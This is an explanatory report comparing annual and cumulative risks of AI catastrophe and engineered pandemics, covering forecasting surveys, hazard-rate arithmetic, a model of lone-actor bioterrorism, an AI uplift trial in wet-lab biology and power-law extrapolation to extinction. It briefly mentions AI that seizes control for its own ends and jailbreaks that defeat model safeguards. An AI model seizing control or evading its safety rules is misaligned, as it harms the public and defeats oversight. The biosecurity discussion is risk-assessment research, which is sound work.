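# Annual risk of AI catastrophe and of engineered pandemics, and how timelines change the comparison

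## What is being compared, and in what units

Global catastrophic risks are disasters large enough to damage human civilisation as a whole. Researchers who study them often rank the possible causes by probability, and many rank advanced AI and engineered pandemics high. Advanced AI here means AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do. An engineered pandemic begins with a pathogen that people have deliberately modified or designed. Donors, governments and people choosing a career use such rankings to decide where extra effort should go. A common method, ITN, ranks causes by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far more work would reduce the problem) and neglectedness (how little work others already do). The probability of catastrophe affects importance, so a mistake in comparing two probabilities carries through to the final ranking.

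A person can consistently believe that a pandemic is the likelier disaster over the next few years and that AI is the larger danger this century. Laboratories that could start an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, already exist and will still exist in the next few years. Such a person expects most of the AI danger to come from systems more capable than today's, so it is small now and large later. Risks that build up for as long as the world stays the same are called state risks, and risks that come with passing through a change are called transition risks. Reducing each belief to a single number and comparing the two can mislead, because the numbers may describe different events over different periods.

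### Severity thresholds

Published estimates use at least five definitions of the disaster. The mildest is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic of that size at 0.3% a year. The estimate is for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. "Human-caused" includes both deliberate releases and laboratory accidents, whether or not anybody altered the pathogen, so it covers more than engineered pandemics.

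Three higher thresholds come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions in earlier tournaments). One question about pathogens concerned the death of more than 1% of humanity within five years, or about 80 million people today. This has happened before. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) estimates that the influenza of 1918 killed 1% to 5% of the world's population. The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a human population below 5,000. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the threshold for catastrophe, since the Mongol conquests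 and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

The fifth definition, existential catastrophe, only partly fits this scale. It means human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. A permanent dictatorship run by machines could therefore qualify while killing few people, in which case none of the death counts would include it. The looser term "global catastrophe" has no agreed meaning. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition with a threshold of 10 million deaths (or $10 trillion in damage) and another with a threshold of 10% of the population, about eighty times as many deaths.

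The tournament is useful here because the same people answered at more than one threshold. The medians below are for the period to 2100. Those for AI come from an account that Hadshar wrote with the institute, and those for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Event by 2100 | Engineered pathogen: superforecasters | Engineered pathogen: biorisk experts | AI: superforecasters | AI: AI experts |
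|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity killed within five years | 4% | 10.25% | – | – |
| More than 10% killed within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.01% | 1% | 0.38% | 3% |

Comparisons within a row are fair. The superforecasters thought AI a little under three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to kill a tenth of humanity, and 38 times as likely to cause extinction. Comparisons across rows can mislead. Comparing the superforecasters' 4% for a pathogen killing 1% of humanity with their 0.38% for extinction from AI would make pathogens seem about ten times as dangerous, even though they rated AI the more likely cause in both rows where they judged both.

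There is also no fixed ratio for converting estimates from one threshold to another. Between the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction, the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens falls by a factor of 80, while their estimate for AI falls by a factor of less than 6. The biorisk experts' estimate for pathogens falls by a factor of only 3. The superforecasters and biorisk experts were therefore within a factor of four of each other on whether an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity, but a factor of 100 apart on whether one would cause extinction. Anyone who rescales an estimate from one threshold to another has to take a position on how likely a catastrophe of that size is to end in extinction, which is where the two groups disagree.

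Some of the forecasts also have little support. The institute's funders worried that open discussion of how pathogens might kill billions would spread dangerous ideas, so forecasters answered the two more severe pathogen questions in a one-off survey without writing out their reasons. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final round. All the forecasts date from October 2022 or soon after, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and are now out of date, especially for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument barely moved superforecasters and experts towards each other. Results since then have not settled their disagreement. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions, resolved by mid-2025, that the Forecasting Research Institute covers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy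 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Annual and cumulative risk

The sources cover different periods as well as different events. The LLM survey covers a single year. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US government, looks 30 years ahead because the law required that period. It describes the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe as deeply uncertain and reports little evidence on engineered or accidentally released pathogens. The tournament's longest-range questions run to 2100, and other estimates cover 100 years.

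Two quantities help to sort this out. The annual risk is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before (statisticians call it a hazard rate). The cumulative risk is the probability that the event happens at least once within a stated period. Write *h* for the annual risk. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*, and if *h* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The cumulative risk *P* is whatever remains:

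P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

Solving for *h* gives the annual risk that would produce a known cumulative one:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For a 10% risk over a century, *h* is about 0.00105, or 0.105% a year, because the hundredth root of 0.9 is about 0.99895. Simple division would give 0.1%, which is close enough for most purposes, but the error grows with the risk. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century. Aird (2020), who built a database of published estimates, converts this to 0.71% a year over the remaining 97 years, where division would give 0.52%.

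All of this holds only if the annual risk is constant. When it varies, the chance of getting through the whole period is the product of the chances of getting through each year, and infinitely many sequences of annual risks give the same product. A risk of 0.105% a year for a hundred years comes to 10%. A risk of zero for fifteen years, 1.05% a year for the next ten, and zero for the remaining seventy-five also comes to 10%. Someone planning for the first decade faces a risk of about 1% in the first case and none in the second, so the century figure alone doesn't show how much risk they face.

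*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, converts forecasts for 2100 into annual risks using the formula above, with *n* = 78 for the years from 2023 to 2100. Applying the same method to the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe gives 0.028% a year, or about 0.22% by the end of 2030. But the superforecasters' median forecast for 2030 was 0.01%, about twenty times lower. They plainly expected most of the risk to come later, so an annual average taken from their 2100 forecast overstates their estimate of the near-term risk.

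### Toby Ord's two estimates

The best-known comparison of the two causes is in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with ours, and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These figures are totals for the century, with no breakdown by year. They are equally consistent with an AI risk that starts at once and with one that stays near zero until 2060. If the annual rates were constant, they would be 0.105% for AI and 0.034% for engineered pandemics, and AI would be three times as dangerous every year.

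Estimates in the same units can still be for different events. The LLM survey's 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic is nearly three times Ord's AI figure in annual form, but this doesn't show that epidemics are the larger problem. The survey's figure is for an epidemic that causes 100,000 deaths, while Ord's is for the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Both of Ord's numbers are his own judgements, and he presented them that way. He meant them to convey an order of magnitude, and he allowed that each might well be three times too high or too low. That makes the range about 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics, so the two overlap and their order could be reversed. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird finds even a factor of three surprisingly confident for a subject like this. Aird also raises a harder problem, which is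 that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The term might mean only systems that seize control for their own ends, or it might also include obedient systems used by a tyrant and systems that make fatal mistakes while trying to help. Anyone comparing the two risks also has to decide whether an epidemic that a person starts with an AI's help counts under AI or under engineered pandemics.

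Other people's estimates give Ord's figures only limited support. A 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk produced medians of 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 and 2% for extinction from the single biggest engineered pandemic, a ratio close to Ord's. However, Aird warns that people who make such estimates have often read one another's work and talked at length, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. James Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020) argues that both of Ord's figures are far too high. Aird's database records Fodor's alternatives as 0.05% for AI and 0.0002% for engineered pandemics, though Fodor asked readers not to take them very seriously. His AI figure is 250 times his pandemic figure, whereas Ord's is three times. Fodor's ratio also mixes thresholds, because his AI figure is for existential catastrophe by one particular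 route and his pandemic figure is for extinction only.

### AI timelines and conditional risk

A constant annual risk is at least a reasonable first guess for pandemics, but a poor one for AI, because much of the danger from AI depends on when advanced AI arrives. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over that date. People often quote only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, and this hides how wide the distribution may be. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that advanced AI arrives.

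The cumulative risk by a given date is roughly the chance that advanced AI has arrived by then multiplied by the conditional risk. This leaves out harm from weaker systems and any delay between arrival and disaster. Suppose the conditional risk is 10%, and advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2100. The cumulative risk is then 2% by 2035 and 8% by 2100. If new evidence raises the chance of arrival by 2035 to 60% but doesn't change the chance by 2100, the risk by 2035 triples to 6% and the risk by 2100 stays at 8%.

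Keeping the two quantities apart also shows where people disagree. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by way of AI. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% under this supposition, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' therefore fell from about nine to six. Different expectations about the date seem to explain some of the gap, but on these medians, and with only about twenty experts replying, most of it came from disagreement over how dangerous AGI would be once it existed.

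## The annual risk of a human-caused epidemic

Researchers have estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic by counting past epidemics, asking experts, and modelling the steps an attacker would have to complete. For an epidemic that kills roughly 100,000 people or more, most published estimates are between 0.1% and 0.4% a year, before accounting for better AI. These estimates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, partly because the same few people worked on several of them.

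### Counting past epidemics

For natural pathogens, the historical record is long enough to estimate a rate from. In the 2022 tournament, forecasting teams looked up how often a pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams reports that their figures were usually between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, and most often between 0.3% and 0.35%. The figures depended on the starting date and on which events were counted, since nobody knows accurately how many people died in epidemics many centuries ago. Several teams noted that if their rate stayed constant, the chance of such an epidemic by 2100 would be about 20% to 24%.

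Most forecasters gave estimates below the historical rate. For a non-engineered pathogen, the superforecasters' median was 3.63% by 2100 and the biorisk experts' was 8.14%, or about 0.05% and 0.11% a year. They cited antibiotics, vaccines, disease surveillance and better general health. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck populations with no previous exposure to the pathogen, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that in a connected world a disaster on that scale would need a pathogen new to everyone. Faster travel, ageing populations and changes in land use were reasons for a higher estimate. Even on the pandemic question with the best data, forecasters' judgement lowered the estimate to roughly a third to a seventh of the historical rate.

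The record is less help with smaller epidemics. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) takes an average of about 300,000 deaths per epidemic, with a range of 10,000 to 100 million, from a historical analysis by Marani and colleagues (2021), who later corrected their paper. He reasonably uses this figure to judge how bad an epidemic might be once it has started, but it doesn't measure how often a person will start one.

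No deliberate biological attack is known, or even suspected, to have killed 100,000 people. Righetti cites a review of bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019 that found nine deaths, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the base rate of attempted, sophisticated modern attacks with biological agents at effectively zero, and contrasts this with computer security, where analysts can consult decades of incident records.

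The tournament teams disagreed about which events in this record to count. Some wanted to count only confirmed, successful uses of a biological weapon, others wanted to include attempts and suspected uses, and others wanted to include cases where someone would have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Most teams counted only events that would have met the terms of the question, and so found none for nearly every question about weapons. The exception was the question about state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, for which they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

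Zero events still carry some information. The usual upper bound is the annual risk *h* at which so long a quiet spell would happen only 5% of the time. For the eighty years since 1945 the calculation is

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

or close to three divided by the number of years, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. An annual risk of 10% is therefore very hard to square with the record. Almost every figure that anybody seriously proposes is compatible with it. At 0.3% a year, the chance of eighty quiet years is 79%. At 0.01% it is 99%, and even at 1.5% it is 30%. Ruling out 0.3% at the same standard would take about a thousand quiet years.

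There is no lower bound. With zero events, any single best estimate depends mostly on the convention used to calculate it. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with an event and one without, gives 1.2% a year for the same eighty years. Adding half a year of each, another common choice, gives 0.6%.

The bound also assumes that next year will resemble the past eighty years. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States alone now produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and more people have advanced training than in 2001. More people could therefore do harm, so the old rate may be too low for today. But attacks have not visibly increased even though the number of skilled people has grown greatly, which suggests that willingness to attack is rarer than the skill to do so.

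Accidents complicate the count further, because "human-caused" includes them and the number of past cases may not be zero. The tournament's organisers faced this problem when they asked about laboratory escapes, with Covid in mind, and they decided to count fractions of events. If a panel of experts thought it 30% likely that an outbreak had come from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event. The 30% was an illustration, not a claim about Covid. But if someone did give a laboratory origin for Covid a 30% chance and counted nothing else since 1945, the historical rate of human-caused epidemics would be 0.3 events in eighty years, or about 0.4% a year. That figure, which rests entirely on one disputed case, is close to what the experts in the next survey said.

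### Asking experts

Because there are so few cases to count, most published estimates are based on judgement. The largest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), the source of the 0.3% a year estimate for 2028. Its experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of these experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalist forecasters in the survey were superforecasters.

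The survey also asked how the probability would change in thirteen scenarios, each of which supposed that AI had reached some capability by the first quarter of 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. The experts' median rose fivefold in that scenario, to 1.5%, and several other scenarios produced increases of about that size. The superforecasters' estimate started slightly higher, at 0.38%, but less than doubled, to 0.7%, so the two groups differed considerably on how much the test result matters.

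Medians also don't show how far individuals disagree. The spread is clearest in a newer survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists nearly the same question about 2028, but also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. At the current rate, that range runs from one such outbreak in 20,000 years to one a century.

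Estimates also depend on the form of the question. In 2022 the tournament asked how many attacks with biological weapons would each kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. The median biorisk expert answered zero, while the superforecasters' medians for state and non-state attacks added up to 0.19, or about 0.7% a year from weapons alone. Adding medians is a rough method, but here the superforecasters gave the higher estimate, whereas the experts usually did on biological risk. The superforecasters' figure was also higher than any baseline the 2025 panels gave for weapons and accidents combined.

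AI has since met one of the conditions in the 2025 survey. While the study was still under way, the institute worked with SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the virology test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched top virologists on it in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks it likely that AI has also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that later models' scores on the virology test have kept rising, and notes that the scientists who set the human baseline were answering questions in their own specialities.

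There are reasons to doubt that the annual risk is now 1.5%, although a perfectly consistent forecaster who had said "0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passes the test" would now have to give that figure. The 0.3% already included whatever chance each person gave to the test result, and that chance can't have been more than one in five, since a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already comes to 0.3%. People who thought the result so unlikely probably imagined that if it happened by early 2026, AI would be far ahead of expectations in every respect, including hands-on laboratory work. The real models passed the test without being that far ahead. When the institute ran its newer survey, some months after o3's result, the median was still 0.3%. The two panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anybody changed their mind, but it does suggest that specialists who know about the result don't treat it as a fivefold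 increase in danger.

The group was more than five years out on the speed of AI progress, so its baseline of 0.3% may also be wrong. Without a record of attacks to check against, the estimate depends heavily on who is on the panel. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that panels of this kind need biosecurity experts who can interpret a test score, specialists in biological weapons who can judge whether a threat is realistic, and people who work in biodefence.

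The experts surveyed were more hopeful about safeguards. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most capable models private and protected them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and if major economies also required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

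Neither set is fully in place. Some developers still publish capable models for anyone to download and modify. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades of largely voluntary DNA screening, with American policy only now moving towards enforcement. In February 2026 Transformer reported that no American rule yet required screening. President Biden's 2023 order would have covered federally funded researchers, but President Trump rescinded it before the requirement took effect, and the deadline for a replacement framework passed without one. The 0.4% forecast is for a world with better rules than we have now, so it shouldn't serve as an estimate of the present risk.

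### Building the figure from its parts

Righetti's report breaks an attack into stages, estimates each and multiplies the estimates, rather than estimating the risk of an epidemic directly. He wrote it at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, to work out how many deaths a worrying test result for an AI model would imply. It covers only "lone wolves", individuals or very small groups who set out to cause an epidemic with a virus they have made, and excludes states, larger terrorist groups and accidents. He chose this group because, according to several earlier assessments, trained individuals and moderately resourced groups might already succeed without AI, so AI's extra contribution would be largest among people who can't.

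The estimate combines six numbers. The first four are the number of people who have the resources, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. The fifth is the chance that an attack spreads into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%. The sixth is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

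The table gives his central values for the first four links. The number after an arrow applies to a scenario with much more helpful AI. The bottom row is calculated from the rows above it.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the resources | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
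| Could complete the plan without being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

(Righetti's own tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but his survey treats it as a success rate, and only that reading comes anywhere near his totals. His summary also has 33% where the detailed table has 26%.)

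The bottom row adds up to about 0.008 capable attempts a year without AI, or one every 120 years. One attempt in five spreads, so the annual risk is about 0.16%. Righetti's simulations, which draw each link at random from a range of plausible values, give 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. In the AI scenario, there are 0.057 capable attempts a year, or one about every 18 years, and his risk estimate rises to 1.05%, with a range of 0.15% to nearly 13%.

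He estimates 2,000 annual deaths without AI and 14,000 with it. These figures are lower than the products of the central values, nearly 4,000 and about 26,000, because he reports the median of his simulations. "Expected deaths" ordinarily means the average, which is higher than the median when a distribution has a long upper tail. Comparisons between causes that use his figures would therefore understate the expected deaths from human-caused epidemics.

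The trained biologists are a tiny group, but they account for about three-quarters of the attempts in the scenario without AI, because they are far more able than the others and Righetti assumes they are also more likely to try. In the AI scenario they account for about a fifth, and most of the new risk comes from graduates who couldn't have done the laboratory work without AI.

Some of the increase from AI comes from a different assumption. Righetti supposes that more people will be willing to try an attack if they know an AI can help them, so he doubles the rate of attempts among people without a biology PhD. Without that doubling, the same arithmetic gives about 0.7% a year instead of 1.05%, so around 40% of the increase depends on a psychological effect for which there can hardly be any data. He lists the share of people who would turn to such an attack among the weakest parts of his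 evidence, along with whether the pathogen would spread, and lists the number of people and the severity of epidemics among the strongest.

He also had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters review the model between March and April 2025. Their median estimate was 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% for the AI scenario. Their ranges widened at each stage, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

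Two pairs of numbers are cited as Righetti's result. The full report gives 0.15% rising to 1.0% as his own estimate and 0.1% rising to 0.6% as the reviewers'. GovAI's undated web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attributes the 0.1% to 0.6% estimate to Righetti himself. GovAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the most likely explanation is that the two texts come from different drafts. The summary values about 10,000 deaths at $120 billion, while the full report values 12,000 at about $100 billion, so the inputs must have changed. The full report cites work from September 2025, so it is later than the reviewers' survey. It is the better source for his own view, and a writer who quotes 0.1% to 0.6% should credit the reviewers. The choice makes little practical difference because the versions differ by less than a factor of two, while the range around either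 baseline covers a factor of at least 70.

A model like this can support claims about proportions, such as how much the risk would grow if the number of capable novices grew tenfold, and can show which assumption matters most. It is much weaker for estimating the level of the risk. Righetti notes that experts with similar models have reached very different conclusions before, as Fouchier and Klotz did in 2015 on laboratory accidents.

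Righetti's baseline also doesn't independently confirm the expert survey, although the two numbers are close. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* has Righetti as its second author. His estimate of how many people could make a virus uses data from that survey, and the institute recommended the five superforecasters because they had answered it well. The reviewers had also read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers, which he says gave them more information but anchored them to his numbers. Subtracting his 0.15% for lone wolves from the survey's 0.3% would not give a reliable figure for the risk from states, groups and accidents, because both numbers are far too uncertain.

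### Testing the effect of AI

An experiment can test part of the AI scenario, which is an advantage over the rest of the subject. Righetti defined the scenario by two results. In the first, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in three months by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. In the second, AI helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

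In the summer of 2025 a non-profit called Active Site ran a trial close to the first of these. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Its 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI tools. The others could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group any laboratory technique, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

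Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference is not statistically significant. The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

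With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, they calculate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in a post hoc statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have no effect or even make success slightly less likely. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.3 times, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

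A weak trial can still rule out a large effect. The raw counts give an approximate 95% interval for the difference, from ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. The ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario lies just outside this range. The comparison is loose because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and allowed eight weeks, whereas Righetti specified three months for the whole job. But the result is evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not reached his threshold for laboratory help.

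If AI made everybody 1.3 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, in line with the trial's estimate, and changed nothing else, the annual risk in his model would rise from 0.16% to 0.21%. At the top of the trial's range, 2.35 times, it would be 0.38%. Both are well below 1.05%. But this calculation applies the trial's result to everybody, when the trial tested only novices, and in his model most of the risk without AI comes from trained biologists. If AI gave novices no help but doubled the biologists' success rate, as his scenario assumes, the risk would be about 0.28%.

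Evidence about trained people is thinner and mostly concerns written plans. In 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which 33 biologists with doctoral-level training worked on protocols for catastrophic biological scenarios. With AI they scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of their plans was judged fully workable. The effect was clearer than among novices in the laboratory, and most of the specialists in Transformer's article worried more about trained people than about novices. The test doesn't show that AI would have helped those biologists in the laboratory, and no published trial seems to have tested that.

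The developers' own decisions are also evidence, though awkward to use. Each large company sets capability thresholds in advance and tightens its safeguards when a model reaches one, or when tests can no longer rule that out. In early 2025 no model had gone above OpenAI's high risk level or the third of Anthropic's safety levels. In December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with third-level protections, citing the model's demonstrated abilities, and said that the model did not need the fourth level. Anthropic also said it was unsure how help measured in a test carries over to the real world and knew little about who the attackers might be.

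These statements are some evidence that the risk is rising, because within a year the companies went from ruling the danger out to saying that they could not, despite their commercial interest in an unrestricted product. But they don't show how much more likely attacks have become, since a company can adopt stronger safeguards simply because it can't rule out a danger. The thresholds also cover only what a model can do for a user, which is one link in Righetti's chain, and not how many people want to cause an epidemic.

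A better way to estimate annual risk from a test is to ask forecasters for their estimates of the risk before and after the result. The institute did this with the Active Site trial. Its 77 respondents had expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both rates and greatly overestimated AI's benefit. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, though the groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance.

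Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the results. Their median probability of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half kept their forecast the same, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasts changed little even though the result surprised almost everyone, which fits the view that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

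The respondents also estimated the annual risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models had the opposite result. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 panel gave for a world where half of non-experts could make influenza. Parry and colleagues summarise the first case as a doubling of the risk for a fivefold gain in skill. The risk rises more steeply in Righetti's model, sevenfold for a gain of ten percentage points, but his scenario also includes help with planning and more people willing to try.

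These are hypothetical for now. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, which their makers have since replaced, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The forecasters expected a repeat to find 7% of novices succeeding with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their record gives little reason to adjust those numbers up or down. Specialists expected AI to take five years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and then expected it to be several times more useful in the laboratory than it was.

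## From a large epidemic to human extinction

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people leaves more than 99.99% of humanity alive. To get from the experts' 0.3% a year for such an epidemic to an annual risk of extinction, we need a second number, the chance that an epidemic of at least that size goes on to kill everybody:

annual risk of extinction = annual risk of a large epidemic × chance that a large epidemic ends in extinction

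If a large epidemic has a 1 in 100 chance of causing human extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 0.003%, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, the annual risk is 0.000003%. Researchers can't estimate this chance from how often it has happened, because no epidemic has ended in human extinction. They have instead extrapolated from past death tolls to larger ones than any on record, or argued about each step that would have to go wrong.

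### Extending the record of death tolls

Disasters with large death tolls are rarer than those with small ones, and a tail distribution describes how quickly the frequency falls as the toll rises. To fit one, a researcher lists past events and works out, for each toll *x*, the share of events that killed more than *x*. If both axes of the graph are logarithmic, the points often lie close to a straight line, which means that they follow a power law:

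P(deaths above x) = C × x^(−a)

*C* sets the overall level of the line and *a* sets its steepness. If *a* is 1, a disaster with ten times the deaths is ten times rarer. If *a* is 0.5, it is only about three times rarer. To estimate the risk of extinction, the researcher extends the line past the worst event on record until the death toll equals the world's population.

Suppose the annual risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 0.3%. The world's population of about 8 billion is 80,000 times as large, so the annual risk of an epidemic that kills everyone is lower by a factor of 80,000^a. The table shows the resulting risk for four values of *a*.

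| Exponent *a* | The risk falls by a factor of | Annual risk that everybody dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 100 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 0.5 | 280 | 1 in 94,000 |
| 0.7 | 2,700 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 1 in 27 million |

Each 0.1 added to the exponent *a* cuts the estimated risk to about a third. Researchers have published exponents of 0.41 for wars, 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, and about 1 for catastrophes of all kinds. The estimate is nearly 800 times higher with an exponent of 0.41 than with an exponent of 1, even if the power law holds all the way to extinction.

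The exponent of about 1 comes from *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, an annual rate of about 2%. For events that kill 10%, his fitted line gives about 0.2% a year. These rates include wars and famines. Only four of the 17 events that killed at least 1% in his full record, which starts before 1500, were epidemics. Events that killed 0.1% of humanity occurred at about 8% a year, below the 20% that a straight line would give.

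Extending Steinhardt's line from 10% to 100% would give an extinction risk of 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century. He doesn't extend it that far, with good reason. Modern humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, and at 0.02% a year the chance of surviving that long is about 4 in a billion billion. For the kinds of disaster humanity has faced so far, the line must therefore get steeper somewhere between the worst events on record and extinction.

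*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a forum post by Vasco Grilo, extrapolates from past epidemics to human extinction. Grilo used Marani and colleagues' data on epidemics from 1500 to 2023, adjusted for unrecorded deaths in earlier centuries. He then fitted a power law to the two worst years, the three worst, and so on up to all 524, and each time calculated the annual probability that deaths would exceed the whole population. This probability was 0.08% when he used only the years in which at least 1.31% of humanity died, and about 10^(−34) when he used only the two worst years.

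The two results come from the same data and formula. By Grilo's estimates, epidemics killed 10.1% and 10.3% of humanity in the two worst years, 1519 and 1520. These tolls are so close that a line through them is almost vertical, with an exponent above 30. Grilo accepts that two points are too few to support a conclusion. He concludes that a pandemic could cause extinction "at least on priors", but in reply to a comment he guesses that the annual probability of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 10^(−10).

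Readers of the post found other problems. The nine worst years were all in the sixteenth century and all involved epidemics among the previously unexposed peoples of the Americas, so they are a poor guide to a connected world. One commenter had analysed the same data and found that a truncated power law, which falls away faster at the extreme, also fitted well and gave much lower probabilities. The record may therefore overstate the danger from natural epidemics. Another commenter, who was more worried about human-made pandemics, pointed out that the record contains almost nothing about them.

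### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models

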